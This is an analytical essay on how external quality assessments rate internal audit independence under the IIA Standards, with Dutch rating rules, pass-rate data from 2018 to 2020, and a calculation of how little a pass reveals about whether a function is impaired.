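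Comparing the risk assessment with the plan would not help either if the function had lowered its rating for rebates from high to medium before dropping the audit. The assessor would then need the earlier version of the risk assessment as well.

An assessor who read only the charter, the minutes and the annual confirmation would find no problems at this company. The assessor would probably find both problems by also asking for the pay letter and the draft plans, and spending an hour with the audit manager who wrote the plans. The Standards do not specifically require any of these extra steps.

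### When the parties agree to drop a condition

The chief audit executive, the board and senior management may agree that an essential condition is unnecessary for conformance. The chief audit executive must then document the reasons and the alternative conditions that make up for the missing one. The IIA also says that a function that misses a requirement for auditors may still conform with the standard if it documents the circumstances, the alternative action, the effect and the rationale.

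If a public body pays its chief audit executive on a fixed civil service scale, the board's views on pay would not affect the salary, so failing the body for not asking for them would make the assessment less accurate.

The person a condition protects has to negotiate it with the people it restrains. Suppose the invented company's managers propose that the committee need not comment on the chief audit executive's bonus, because a company-wide formula sets everyone's bonus, and that the committee chair review the formula once a year instead. This is a reasonable substitute if the formula leaves no discretion, but a poor one if a quarter of the bonus depends on the chief financial officer's score for "personal contribution". The chief audit executive would find it hard to point this out to the person who gives the score.

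A chief audit executive who does not accept the reasons for leaving out a condition may conclude that the function cannot conform with the Standards. The IIA then expects the executive to document why the board or management will not cooperate and to make the record available to the external assessor. The assessor may therefore learn more when the executive disputes an omission than when they accept it.

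If an agreed alternative has replaced a condition, the assessor should test it in the same way as the original condition. For example, a memo may require the chair to review the bonus formula every year, but the assessor needs the chair's notes from the last review as evidence that it took place. People outside the organization should ask which conditions it has dropped and what replaced them, because they cannot learn either from an overall rating.

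### Who counts as the board

Many of these tests depend on who the "board" is. The IIA's definition includes company boards and their audit committees, trustees, elected officials and political appointees. If an organization has several governing bodies, the term covers whichever of them can give internal audit its authority and role. If it has none, its head can count as the board.

In an organization run by one person, the top manager would also be the "board," so an internal audit function could meet most of the conditions without gaining much protection. The chief audit executive would confirm the function's independence each year to the person best able to threaten it. That person would also approve the plan and budget, authorize the chief audit executive's removal, and meet privately with the chief audit executive as the board.

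Some Illinois agencies come close to this. According to the test matrix, state law requires the chief internal auditor to report directly to the agency's chief executive officer, who also approves the two-year audit plan. The law also gives the chief internal auditor a five-year term, which offers some job security that does not depend on getting along with the agency head.

If the governing structure does not support organizational independence, the IIA's Standard 7.1 requires the chief audit executive to document the features that limit it and any safeguards that might help. When an organization has no separate board, this document is worth requesting. It is more useful than the rating, which may be favourable even if the safeguards are weak.

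The term "board" can also be unclear in organizations that do have boards. Large Dutch companies often have an executive board that manages the business and a supervisory board that oversees it. IIA Netherlands interprets "senior management and the board" as the executive board, the audit committee and the supervisory board together, and notes that it is debatable whether the executive board is part of the "board". The chief financial officer usually sits on the executive board, so the executive board's approval of the audit plan is approval by management. A reader needs to know whether the supervisory board or its audit committee also approved the plan.

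The Chartered IIA's *External Quality Assessment Checklist*, written for the 2017 standards, begins with spaces for the assessor to record who "board" and "senior management" refer to in the organization. If a report uses these terms without explaining them, the reader should first find out who they refer to, because the answer affects the meaning of almost every finding on independence.

### How far back the assessor looks

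IIA Netherlands tells assessors to determine the function's current situation, not how it has performed over the past five years, and to use a fairly short reference period for audit files, such as the last 6, 12 or 18 months. It reasons that assessments are meant for learning and improvement, so there is little point in reviewing practices that the function has since changed.

Sampling only recent files makes sense for a function that wants advice, but someone who wants to know how the organization treats its auditors under pressure would often prefer a longer history. If the chief financial officer suppressed a finding two and a half years ago, the file would be too old for the assessor's sample. The assessor might still hear about it in an interview, but could treat it as out of scope, particularly if the company has a new chief financial officer.

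The short period also lets an organization prepare for the assessment. A company could commission a preparatory review, move the chief audit executive's reporting line to the chief executive, start private meetings and invite the assessor nine months later. The assessor would then see nine months of good practice, perhaps with three private meetings in the minutes. The improvement may be real and lasting, but it would not yet have been tested in a serious disagreement.

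The conclusions also apply to a single date, typically the last day of on-site fieldwork. The IIA calls this a "point-in-time" assessment. In a report on the internal audit service of UN Women, for example, IIA Quality Services (2023) gave its conclusions as of 23 January 2023 and warned that later changes might affect the service in unforeseeable ways. Anyone reading such a report in its fourth year should check whether the chief audit executive, the committee chair and the chief financial officer are still the same people. If two of the three have changed, the evidence on conduct is mostly about their predecessors.

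### What documents rarely show

An assessor can compare a draft audit report with the final version. If a "serious failure" to check supplier invoices in the draft becomes an "opportunity to strengthen" the checks in the final version, the assessor can ask who requested the change and whether new facts justified it. Managers often have good reasons for correcting a draft. The comparison works only if someone wrote the criticism down. An auditor who expects an argument may leave the point out of the draft, or mention it informally to the manager and not pursue it.

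Even written cases are hard to find in a small sample. IIA Netherlands bases its scoring method on four audit files and tells assessors to adjust the method if they need substantially more for a representative sample. Suppose a function completed 60 audits in 18 months and toned down the findings of one. A random selection of four files would include that audit about 7 percent of the time. If the function had toned down six, the selection would include at least one about 35 percent of the time. The assessor would still have to notice that the findings had been toned down.

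Audits that nobody proposes leave even less evidence. If the internal auditors learned years ago that the chief executive's acquisitions were off limits, the subject may not appear in any draft plan, and the auditors may cautiously rate its risk as medium. The assessor would need to know enough about the business to wonder why a company that buys three competitors a year never audits the purchases. This is a practical reason to choose an assessor with industry experience, which the Standards only suggest.

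The ethics rules partly address this. Standard 1.1 forbids auditors to conceal or omit findings, and requires the chief audit executive to maintain an environment in which auditors feel supported when they report legitimate results. But IIA Netherlands acknowledges that auditors' behaviour is often difficult to determine, so it has assessors look at what the function does to encourage the right behaviour and how it has handled incidents. Its examples for honesty and courage include ethics training, performance reviews and feedback from stakeholders. An audit team could do well on all of these and still avoid writing about the chief executive's projects.

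Confidential interviews are the best available way to find out about habits that weaken independence, if the assessor asks specific questions. Most auditors will answer yes to "Are you independent?", so it is more useful to ask which audit they would do next if nobody could object, or when a finding last changed after a meeting with management. The assessor can ask several auditors the same questions and see whether the same department keeps coming up.

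Interviews have weaknesses too, because staff may not speak candidly. The chief audit executive often arranges the interviews and so knows who spoke to the assessor and when. In a team of three, almost any specific criticism can be traced to the person who made it. Staff may also hesitate because the assessor discusses problems with the chief audit executive as they arise. If the chief audit executive is the one softening the findings, a junior auditor has little reason to mention it.

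The assessor must also decide what to do with an account that nobody can document. The IIA's advice to corroborate interviews is sound, since an auditor with a grudge might exaggerate, but following it too strictly would leave out of the report pressure that people take care not to put in writing. The assessor can instead use the account as a lead, for instance by asking for earlier drafts of a particular plan. The assessor can also recommend that the audit committee receive an annual list of the audits that the function considered and dropped, with the reasons. This recommendation would not expose anyone who had spoken in confidence, and at the invented company it would have brought the rebates audit to the committee's attention.

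## How findings are turned into a rating

An assessor grades each requirement in the Standards, then combines the grades into ratings for the 52 standards, the 15 principles and the whole function. The same four grades apply at every level. The IIA's manual uses "conformance" for requirements and standards and "achievement" for principles and the overall rating. An assessor might therefore report that a function generally conforms with Standard 7.1 and generally achieves Principle 7, which covers independent positioning and includes Standard 7.1.

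The rules for combining grades allow some shortfalls at each level, so an assessor can find that a function has not met the aim of the standard on organizational independence and still give the function the second-highest overall rating.

### The four grades

IIA Netherlands assigns grades according to whether there are gaps, whether the internal audit function still achieves the intent of the standard or principle, and, if it does not, how much it has to correct.

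| Grade | Gaps | Intent achieved? | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Yes | None |
| General | One or more | Yes | Does not affect the grade |
| Partial | One or more | No | Relatively small |
| Nonconformance or nonachievement | One or more | No | Relatively large |

The annual confirmation of independence under Standard 7.1 can illustrate all three lower grades. If it came two months late one year, general conformance would be reasonable, because the board still learned what it needed to know. If the chief audit executive confirmed independence on time but left out a department's refusal to hand over data, the confirmation did not achieve its purpose. A single omission of this kind is easy to correct, which points to partial conformance. A function that has never kept a record of such incidents has much more to correct, and the assessor could grade it as nonconforming.

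How much correction a weakness needs is a poor measure of how seriously it affects independence. A function without an audit manual may need months to write one, but a board that lacks the power to dismiss the chief audit executive could take it over with a single resolution. The missing manual could therefore earn a lower grade than the board's lack of power.

*External Quality Assessment Outcome* (Smith, 2026), a paper for the audit committee of Kent County Council in England, reprints the IIA's definitions of the ratings, which refer to impact. A function that misses a requirement partially conforms with the standard if the effect is "significant enough" to justify that grade. This definition is circular, and in practice the assessor decides. Nonconformance requires shortfalls on more than one requirement, so taken literally, the definitions do not allow a function to fail a standard over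 a single requirement, however badly it misses it.

Not every assessor understands "intent" in the same way. In the IIA's definitions, it is the intent of the standard, meaning its purpose. CLA, an accounting firm that carries out assessments, describes it in *The Global Internal Audit Standards* (2025) as the function's own intent to conform when resources are limited. CLA adds that an assessor who considers spoken evidence might still reach a rating of general conformance. The firm mainly has in mind small or less mature functions and the public sector, and gives the example of a function that cannot produce a comprehensive audit manual but can write a more modest one.

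That approach is sensible for manuals but risky for independence. A chief audit executive may sincerely want to be independent while the chief financial officer decides their bonus. On CLA's reading, this sincerity could count in the function's favour, although it does not reduce the chief financial officer's influence. The IIA's wording supports the stricter reading.

The rating also limits how a function may describe its work. Full achievement allows it to claim full conformance, and general achievement only general conformance. With partial achievement, it cannot claim that all its work conformed, but it may be able to claim that some activities did.

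### How the scale has changed

The assessment method for the previous edition of the Standards had only three grades, which were general conformance (the highest), partial conformance and nonconformance. According to IIA-Australia, a function could receive general conformance even if it only partially conformed with some standards. To be rated as full achievement, a function must now fully conform with all 52 standards and fully achieve all 15 principles and the purpose statement.

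Similar wording can therefore mean different things in two reports that are both still current. UNICEF (2025), the United Nations children's agency, published a 2024 assessment that found its internal audit "generally conforms", and correctly described this as the top rating. Kent County Council's assessor gave its internal audit service "general achievement" in March 2026, which is the second of four grades. UNICEF's result does not show whether its auditors would have reached full achievement on the newer scale, because the old top grade also included functions with gaps.

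The requirements changed along with the scale. In *GIAS-implementatie*, a presentation on Dutch experience with the new Standards, Hartog and Verbraak-Kolevska (2026) point out that practices assessors used to recommend are now mandatory. A shortcoming that once led to a suggestion, but still allowed the top grade, can now lower the grade.

Some assessors still use a scale whose top grade is general conformance. CIPFA, a British public finance institute, assessed MIAA, an internal audit provider whose clients include local authorities, against the new Standards. MIAA's *Internal Audit External Quality Assessment Outcome* describes the result, "Generally Conforming", as the highest classification that CIPFA awards. IIA Belgium's *Quality Assessment eBook* describes the 2024 manual as the first edition to be authoritative IIA guidance, but IIA Netherlands treats it as recommended guidance,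 so an assessor may have some freedom to depart from it. To interpret "the highest rating" in a press release, a reader needs to know how many grades the assessor used.

A report may also give a maturity level, which is a separate measure. *Why Maturity Assessments Add Value to External Quality Assessments* (Kahl and Woller, 2025) describes the five levels that the IIA's assessment service uses: optimized, sustainable, effective, partially effective and not effective. To be "effective", a function needs at least general achievement on every principle. The higher levels require good ratings on the principles, including Principle 7, but they depend largely on things like data analytics and advising management on strategy. A function therefore does not move from "effective" to "sustainable" by becoming more independent.

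### From requirements to an overall rating

Unlike the IIA's definitions, the Dutch guidelines specify how many shortfalls a function may have before its grade drops, so readers can trace how findings lead to a rating. The guidelines are national rules, so an assessor in another country could reach a different rating from the same findings.

IIA Netherlands published version 1.0 of the guidelines on 16 December 2024 and planned to review it during 2025. That version still appears to be current. Hartog, the guidelines' contact for comments, did not mention a new one in the June 2026 presentation.

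The assessor grades requirements first, then standards, then principles. For most of the Standards, the assessor counts the requirements that the function meets only partially or not at all. The guidelines mark some requirements as critical, and a partial or failing grade on one of these usually carries over to the whole standard. Some standards are likewise critical to their principle. For the ethics standards, the guidelines mostly replace the count with a written description of each grade.

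For the standards on audit engagements, the assessor grades each requirement in every selected audit file and then combines the results across files. If one file fails, the assessor investigates whether the problem was a one-off or part of a pattern. IIA Netherlands' *Aantal te beoordelen opdrachten bij kwaliteitstoetsingen* (2025) sets a minimum number of files for assessments from January 2026. The minimum is three for the smallest functions and ten for a function with 30 staff. The assessor must choose from a full list of the past year's completed engagements and may not rely only on those the chief audit executive proposes. Until now, Dutch assessment reports have seldom explained how the assessor selected the files.

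The last step combines the 15 principles into an overall rating. To get a particular rating, a function must stay within every limit in that rating's row of the table.

| Overall rating | Principles 1–12 | Principles 13–15 | All 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full achievement | All full | All full | All full |
| General achievement | At most one partial | At most one nonachievement, with no partial | At most two partial, with no nonachievement |
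| Partial achievement | At most two partial, with no nonachievement | At most two partial, or one nonachievement and one partial | At most three partial |

Any worse result is rated nonachievement. The guidelines give Principles 13 to 15, on individual engagements, less weight than the other twelve. A nonachievement on any of Principles 1 to 12, including Principle 7, makes the overall rating nonachievement.

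Under these limits, a function can partially conform with one standard in each of the first eight principles and still get general achievement on that principle, provided the standard is not critical. It could therefore partially conform with eight of the 22 standards on ethics and governance and still get general achievement overall, if it did well enough on the rest.

Dutch assessors must use the guidelines, but the overall table is "apply or explain". They are expected to consider the context as well as the totals, and must give the supervisory authority their reasons if they depart from the table. Those reasons can go in the report or in an accompanying document, so an outside reader might see the rating but not why the assessors departed from the table.

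The IIA also treats the overall rating as a judgment. It explained in a September 2024 help page that because the result is a conclusion, falling short of general conformity on one standard would not necessarily make the overall rating "partially conforms", "or the reverse".

### When one critical shortfall leaves the overall rating intact

At the invented company in the previous section, the annual confirmation of independence did not mention the dropped rebates audit. Suppose the assessor finds out, decides that the chief financial officer's request was an incident that may have impaired independence, and grades the confirmation as partially conforming. Suppose also that everything else at the company is in order.

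The annual confirmation is requirement 1 in the Dutch list for Standard 7.1, and it is critical. If a company only partially meets it, the company partially conforms with Standard 7.1, even if it fully meets the other 20 requirements. Standard 7.1 is critical to Principle 7, so the company also only partially achieves that principle.

The overall rating can still be general achievement, because the table allows one partial result among Principles 1 to 12. IIA Netherlands defines partial conformance as not achieving the intent of the standard. The company would therefore have a favourable assessment from an assessor who had concluded that its internal audit function did not achieve the intent of the standard on independence.

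Principle 7 has only one other standard, 7.2, which covers the chief audit executive's qualifications. Under the guidelines, if the company also failed that standard, it would still partially achieve Principle 7, and its overall rating could stay the same.

If the function also had a partial result on, say, Principle 9, which covers planning, it would have two partial results among the first twelve principles, and its overall rating would drop to partial achievement. A company with partial results on Principles 9 and 12 but full conformance with Standard 7.1 would therefore get a lower overall rating than the company that dropped the rebates audit. A reader who compared only the overall ratings would think that the company that dropped the audit had the more independent auditors.

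If the assessor followed the table, an overall rating of general achievement rules out nonconformance with Standard 7.1, the worst result on independence. That grade leads to nonachievement of Principle 7, which leads to an overall rating of nonachievement. Moving from partial conformance to nonconformance on Standard 7.1 can therefore take the overall rating from general achievement straight to nonachievement, so an assessor who wants to avoid a confrontation has a strong reason to stop at partial conformance.

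### When the power to dismiss the auditor is not critical

If another company's audit committee approves the appointment of the chief audit executive, but the chief executive can dismiss that person without the committee's approval, an assessor might reasonably grade the company as partially conforming with requirement 11. That requirement covers the board's authority over appointment and removal, as well as its input on the chief audit executive's performance and pay.

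Requirement 11 is not critical. The guidelines allow up to two shortfalls on non-critical requirements before the grade for Standard 7.1 drops below general conformance, so this company generally conforms even though its chief executive can dismiss the chief audit executive at any time. If the company also meets Standard 7.2, it generally achieves Principle 7, and the shortfall does not count toward the one partial result that the overall table allows.

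The seven critical requirements of Standard 7.1 are:

- the annual confirmation of independence (1)
- a record of the reporting relationships in the charter (2)
- discussion of any roles that might impair independence (3)
- a direct reporting relationship with the board (10)
- the board's insistence that the chief audit executive be senior enough to work without interference (13)
- management's placing of the function at such a level (17)
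- management's recognition of the reporting relationship with the board (18)

These requirements mostly cover the function's formal position and what the chief audit executive tells the board. The list omits pay, the power to dismiss, private meetings with the board and the board's work to prevent interference, though they affect whether an auditor can safely criticize a manager. A strict assessor could partly make up for these omissions. If the chief executive's power to dismiss has already led the auditors to avoid certain subjects, the assessor could conclude that the function cannot work without interference and mark down requirement 13 or 17. The guidelines do not explain how to grade individual requirements, so the assessor must use judgment.

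The assessor also has to decide how many requirements a single problem affects. At the invented company, the audit committee had no say in the chief audit executive's bonus. That could count against both requirement 11, on the board's input, and requirement 21, on management's duty to ask for it. The assessor might give partial grades on both, and a third on requirement 16, on interference with the function's scope, because the rebates audit was dropped. The assessor might also accept the annual confirmation because the chief audit executive had agreed to drop that audit. The company would then have three non-critical shortfalls and partially conform with Standard 7.1. If the assessor counted the bonus only once, there would be two shortfalls and the company would generally conform.

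### Cases the guidelines leave open

The Dutch rules for Standard 7.1 do not specify a rating for partial grades on two or three critical requirements. A partial grade on one gives partial conformance, and partial or failing grades on more than three give nonconformance. Partial conformance is the more natural reading for two or three, since the threshold for nonconformance is higher. But under Standards 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3, two partial grades on critical requirements mean nonconformance. If an assessor applied that stricter rule to Standard 7.1, the overall rating would be nonachievement instead of possibly general achievement.

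A failing grade on one non-critical requirement fits two ratings, general conformance and partial conformance. The rule for general conformance allows up to two requirements with partial or failing grades, while the rule for partial conformance lists a single failing grade as one of its cases. If the board had no say in dismissing the chief audit executive, for example, an assessor could cite the guidelines for either rating. A note beside the rule for general conformance mentions only partial grades, which suggests that the drafters may not have meant to include failures.

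The specific rules for Standard 7.1 also do not cover a single failure on a critical requirement, such as having no direct reporting relationship with the board. The general rule on critical requirements applies instead, so the function does not conform with the standard.

The Dutch version of the guidelines, IIA Netherlands' *DO o.b.v. GIAS* (2024), has the same gaps and overlaps, so these are not translation errors. Assessors may not have met many of these cases yet. Hartog and Verbraak-Kolevska report only 18 Dutch assessments against the new Standards by June 2026.

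The guidelines also bar an assessor from giving general conformance to a function that does not fully meet a standard and is still working on the problem. Taken literally, this rule conflicts with the definition of general conformance, which allows gaps. Kent's assessor found general conformance with the standard on engagement risk assessment although the auditors were still introducing a new template and had training on it planned for May 2026. A Dutch assessor who applied the rule strictly would probably have chosen partial conformance.

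### The case for tolerating gaps

A rating scale that allowed no gaps would fail many good internal audit functions. If a function had a 95 percent chance of fully conforming with each of the 52 standards, and the results were independent, it would have about a 7 percent chance of fully conforming with all of them. If any gap meant failure, the rating would not show a board whether the function had forgotten to update a training record or had let managers rewrite its reports.

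Kent's assessor, John Chesshire, argues that an audit function can reasonably decide not to meet some requirements in full, given its size, its sector and whether meeting them would be good value for money. A three-person audit team in a small town hall, for example, might do more good with another audit of council spending than with a longer technology strategy.

Tolerating one or two partial grades may also make assessors more candid. If any partial grade led to a bad overall rating, an assessor who liked the team would be tempted to leave small problems out of the report, and the board might not find out about them.

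These are good reasons for an overall rating to tolerate gaps when a board wants to know whether its auditors do a competent job on the whole. For someone outside the organization who wants to know whether the auditors are independent of management, the rating for Standard 7.1 is much more useful. Strong results on training and working papers cannot make up for a weak result on independence, because managers may have kept the auditors away from the subjects that mattered most.

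### Finding the rating for Standard 7.1

The table shows how findings on Standard 7.1 affect the ratings under the Dutch rules if the function fully meets all the other standards.

| Finding on Standard 7.1 | Standard 7.1 | Principle 7 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gaps | Full | Full | Full |
| Board has only partial authority over dismissal | General | General | General |
| Annual confirmation leaves out an incident | Partial | Partial | General |
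| No direct reporting relationship with the board | Nonconformance | Nonachievement | Nonachievement |

Full achievement is the only favourable overall rating from which a reader can tell the grade for Standard 7.1. If the overall rating is general achievement, the grade for that standard could be full, general or partial, so the reader needs to check the detailed report.

The front page and summary of an assessment may not show how it rated a particular standard. Smith reproduces a table from the Kent assessment that groups the ratings by domain. It shows that the service fully conformed with three of the nine governance standards and generally conformed with six, but not which ones. Standard 7.1 is listed later, among the suggestions for improvement, as one of the six. In the IIA's *External Quality Assessment Report* (2026) on the city auditor of Edmonton, Canada, the overall conclusion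 is on page 3, conformance by domain starts on page 8, and the rating criteria are in an appendix on page 13.

The comments beside the grade are worth reading too, because a reader could not learn from the grade alone that Kent's head of internal audit was also responsible for counter-fraud work, which someone else needed to check. Chesshire suggested that the charter should refer more explicitly to these responsibilities and explain more clearly how someone else would provide assurance over them. He cited a recent peer review as a good example of how this could work, so there was already some protection in practice. Under the Dutch guidelines, the matter would fall under requirement 5, on recording other roles in the charter, which is not a critical requirement.

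A clearer charter would not necessarily solve a problem with independence. Hartog and Verbraak-Kolevska quote the view that a function meets the requirements because its charter describes the limits on its independence. That description may satisfy a documentation requirement, but a reader still needs to know whether the safeguards work.

Weaknesses in independence can also show up under other standards. Chesshire found that Kent's audit plan made clear when the auditors were not examining a key risk, but was less explicit about why. He rated the service as generally conforming with Standard 9.4, on the audit plan, and wrote that future plans must give the reasons. His report doesn't suggest that anyone had pressed the auditors to leave a subject out. If a manager at another company had done so, a missing explanation in the plan might be the only evidence, and it would not affect the rating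 for Standard 7.1.

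## How often functions pass, and what a pass tells you

In the published Dutch figures, more than nine in ten internal audit functions passed their external quality assessment, and assessors marked down almost none of them on independence. Either nearly all of those functions were independent, or assessors rarely detected the ones that were not. The figures don't show which is true, but they limit how much a pass should change a reader's view of a function's independence.

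Dutch data are useful because the country's supervisory authority receives every report, including the unfavorable ones. The published analyses cover 2018 to 2020, so the assessments are more than five years old. The assessors used the previous edition of the Standards, whose top grade was "generally conforms".

### Dutch results from 2018 to 2020

*Lessons Learned from External Quality Assessments 2018* (Hartog, 2019) covers 35 regular assessments. It excludes two follow-up reviews and two assessments abroad, all four favourable. In 2018, assessors could give only two overall ratings, "conforms" and "does not conform". IIA Netherlands added partial conformance in May 2019, and *Lessons Learned from External Quality Assessments 2019-2020* (Hartog, 2021) uses the new scale for the next 44 assessments.

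| | 2018 | 2019 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments analysed | 35 | 44 |
| Passed | 32 (91%) | 41 (93%) |
| Partially conformed overall | Rating did not exist | 3 |
| Failed | 3 | 0 |
| Generally conformed on independence and objectivity | 34 | 43 |

The drop from three failures to none may not be an improvement, because some of the 2018 failures might have earned partial conformance on the later scale.

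These are also first-time results. One of the three functions that failed in 2018 had passed a follow-up review by the time Hartog wrote. The share of functions that hold a favourable result at any time is therefore probably higher than the share that pass at the first attempt.

### Independence compared with other subjects

For 2019 and 2020, Hartog writes that the positioning of all 44 functions guaranteed their independence, but his chart appears to show only 43 generally conforming with the relevant standard. His breakdowns by year, size and sector also add up to 43, so an error in one chart is unlikely to explain the difference. The standard covered objectivity as well as independence, and the remaining function may have fallen short on objectivity.

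The 2018 analysis has a similar mismatch. Hartog first writes that independence was guaranteed everywhere, then mentions a function where it was "not fully guaranteed" because the chief audit executive had other duties. The chart shows 34 of 35 conforming, which fits the second statement.

The one function that did not conform on independence still passed its assessment overall. It must have been one of the larger functions, all of which passed, because every small function (the equivalent of four or fewer full-time staff) conformed on independence. The three functions that failed overall were all small, so they had met the independence standard. Judging independence by the overall result would therefore have given the wrong answer for all four functions.

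Assessors were much readier to mark functions down on other subjects in 2019 and 2020:

| Subject | Functions below general conformance, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Auditing the organization's risk management | 16 |
| Analysis and evaluation in audit engagements | 16 |
| Auditing the organization's governance | 11 |
| Planning of engagements | 10 |
| Policies and procedures | 10 |
| Quality assurance and improvement program | 3 |
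| Independence and objectivity | 1 |
| Proficiency and due care | 0 |

In general, Dutch assessors were evidently willing to criticize. The share of functions graded below the top on the scope of their work, which includes risk management and governance, rose from 6 percent in 2018 to 30 percent within a year or two. Hartog treats this as a deterioration in the functions' work, but assessors may also have become stricter.

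The contrast between 16 and 1 is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because assessors can find the other failings more easily. They can see that a function has no report on whether risk management works, or that an auditor's file is missing the analysis. If a manager talked the function out of doing an audit, assessors would have no file to examine.

Twelve of the 44 functions received recommendations on independence or objectivity. Most of these were about the annual confirmation of independence to the board and explanations of what could threaten objectivity. In 2020 a function that lacked the confirmation received only advice, but the confirmation is now a critical requirement under the Dutch guidelines. More functions may therefore be marked down on independence even if their relations with management stay the same.

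All 35 small functions in the two analyses conformed on independence, although the IIA's guidance rates it as one of the hardest subjects for them. Hartog credits compensating measures, and reports that even a one-person function met the Standards as a whole. Such measures can work, but a lenient test would also produce this result.

Hartog's charts show that both functions that fell short on independence were in non-profit organizations, where 16 of 18 conformed, compared with all 61 in companies. In his earlier analysis, Hartog suggested that such differences arise partly because the Dutch corporate governance code and other rules more or less require companies to have an internal audit function and set requirements for its position. Two cases are too few to confirm that explanation.

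### Results from elsewhere and since 2020

The IIA's own assessment service has published less. According to the IIA's *Top 5 Challenges with Standards Conformance*, most of its assessments in 2018 ended in general conformance, but it gives no percentage. The five standards with the lowest conformance were:

- having external assessments (67 percent)
- reporting on the quality program (68 percent)
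- carrying out internal assessments (70 percent)
- recognizing the official definition of internal auditing in the charter (76 percent)
- communicating plans and resource needs to the board for approval (79 percent)

Independence is not among them, so at least 79 percent of functions conformed with each standard on independence, but the true figure could be 80 percent or 99 percent. The first item is a little odd, since every function in the sample was having an external assessment at the time, but many of them were presumably late.

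IIA Netherlands analysed more recent Dutch results in 2023. It had not published them when it issued *TKT terugblik 2023 en plan 2024*, the supervisory authority's review of the year, and appears not to have done so since.

Results under the 2024 Standards are scarcer still. Hartog and Verbraak-Kolevska gave no pass rate for the 18 Dutch assessments completed by June 2026. The number is low partly because of timing. IIA Netherlands expected functions due for assessment in 2025 to wait until the second half of the year, when assessors would have limited capacity. IIA Netherlands' list of assessed organizations, *Overzicht getoetste organisaties 2011 t/m 2025*, has nine entries for 2025, all under the previous edition. ONE Risk Advisory assessed seven of the nine, so a national pass rate can depend heavily on one firm's judgment.

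Hartog and Verbraak-Kolevska report that about 20 percent had difficulty involving the management board and the audit committee as the new Standards require. A distracted audit committee leaves the auditors with less protection from an interfering manager, though it is not itself interference. If the difficulty shows up in assessments, more functions should be marked down on governance than in 2019 and 2020.

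### How many functions have an assessment at all

A pass rate covers only functions that have an assessment, and many do not. The largest survey on the subject, in early 2015, covered 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries. In *Internal Audit Quality Assurance and Improvement*, O'Loughlin and Swauger report that 39 percent of those who answered the question said their department had an external assessment at least every five years. The figure was 51 percent in Europe, 48 percent in North America and 26 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean.

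The share of functions was probably lower than 39 percent. Auditors of all ranks answered, so large departments could be counted more times than small ones, and large departments were more likely to follow the quality rules. Among chief audit executives, 58 percent of those in departments of 50 or more said they fully conformed with the requirement for a quality program, compared with 28 percent of those in departments of one to three.

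Departments that skipped the assessment often didn't disclose it. Only 25 percent of respondents said their department had implemented the rule on disclosing nonconformance to senior management and the board. Some of the other departments may have had nothing to disclose, but so many skipped the assessment that this can't be true of most of them.

Participation is higher in the Netherlands, where the authority keeps a list of who is due for assessment. From 2019 to 2022, 221 assessments fell due. According to IIA Netherlands, 54 of these lapsed because the function had closed, no longer had a member of the institute, or was covered by the assessment of a foreign parent's function. By the end of October 2023, 150 of the remaining 167 were complete. The other 17 were postponed, awaiting reassessment or otherwise unfinished. The authority complained that a considerable number of members paid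 too little attention to deadlines.

False claims seem to have been rare among the Dutch functions that did have an assessment. In 2019 and 2020, Hartog found that 27 of 44 did not use the phrase about conformance with the Standards in their audit reports. One of the other 17 used the phrase without justification, because the function was more than five years old and had never had an external assessment.

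### How selection and preparation raise the pass rate

A chief audit executive who expects a bad result can avoid one. In a country without a supervisor, the simplest way is not to commission an assessment. A Dutch executive can ask for a postponement or give up membership. The figures on lapsed assessments don't show how many left to avoid a bad result, because they combine departures with closures and foreign assessments.

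Executives can also commission a preparatory review, which IIA-Australia links to higher ratings. Some functions will respond to it by changing how they work, and others mainly by improving their documents.

The meaning of a pass depends on which response is more common. Suppose 100 functions are due for assessment and managers have compromised the independence of 20. Ten of the 20 postpone the assessment or leave the institute. Of the other ten, four make real changes, four only rewrite their charters, and two do nothing. The assessor marks down one of the six that are still compromised. The published result would be 89 passes out of 90, and five of those passes, or about 6 percent, would belong to compromised functions.

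Now suppose nobody postpones, all 20 improve only their documents, and the assessor again marks down one. Then 99 of the 100 functions pass, and 19 of those 99, or 19 percent, are compromised. Both pass rates round to 99 percent, so an outsider could not tell the two situations apart.

In the first case, where most compromised functions dropped out or reformed before the visit, a pass is fairly good evidence of independence, but little of that evidence comes from the assessor's work. Where assessment is voluntary in practice, the decision to have one may therefore be better evidence of independence than the result.

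A Dutch rule limits how much a function can gain by preparing for an assessment. Since January 2026, according to IIA Netherlands, assessors may not count audit files that an earlier review, such as a preparatory one, has already examined. A function therefore can't have a few files checked, correct them and then submit the same ones. The rule has less effect on the assessment of independence, because functions usually prepare for that by improving their charter or changing their reporting line.

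### What a pass does to the probability

A short calculation shows how much a pass on independence should change a reader's estimate. Let *p* be the share of assessed functions whose independence is impaired, and *d* the share that assessors mark down on independence. Assume that assessors never mark down a sound function. The impaired functions that pass are then *p* − *d* of the total, and all the functions that pass are 1 − *d*. The chance that a function is impaired, given that it passed, is:

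(*p* − *d*) / (1 − *d*)

The Dutch figures for 2019 and 2020 suggest that *d* is 1 in 44, or about 2.3 percent. Nobody has measured *p*, so this example assumes 20 percent. Out of 1,000 functions, 200 would be impaired, and assessors would mark down 23 of them. That leaves 177 impaired functions among 977 passes, so a pass lowers the probability of impairment only from 20 percent to about 18 percent.

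This estimate rests on only one case among 44 functions, so the true rate could be higher. If the 44 functions were a random sample, the upper 95 percent bound on *d* would be about 10 percent. At that rate, assessors would catch half of the impaired functions, and the chance that a passing function is impaired would fall to about 11 percent.

| Assumed share impaired (*p*) | Chance of impairment after a pass, if *d* is 1/44 | Chance of impairment after a pass, if *d* is 10% |
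|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8% | Not possible under the assumption |
| 10% | 7.9% | 0% |
| 20% | 18.1% | 11.1% |
| 40% | 38.6% | 33.3% |

With *d* at 1/44, a pass can lower the estimate by at most 2.3 percentage points, whatever the starting figure. When nearly every function passes, the result rarely separates functions that looked alike beforehand. A fail would be far more informative, but readers rarely see one.

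The assumption about sound functions may make a pass look more useful than it is. If the one function marked down in 2019 and 2020 was actually independent, assessors caught no impaired functions, and a pass would leave the estimate at slightly over 20 percent. The Dutch sample provides even less evidence about companies, since assessors marked down none of the 61 company functions on independence.

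### The case that nearly all assessed functions are independent

The 20 percent is an assumption, and a critic could fairly call it too high. If only 3 percent of assessed functions are impaired, the pass rate is high because most functions are unimpaired. A *d* of 1/44 then means that assessors catch about three quarters of the impaired functions, and the chance of impairment after a pass is below 1 percent.

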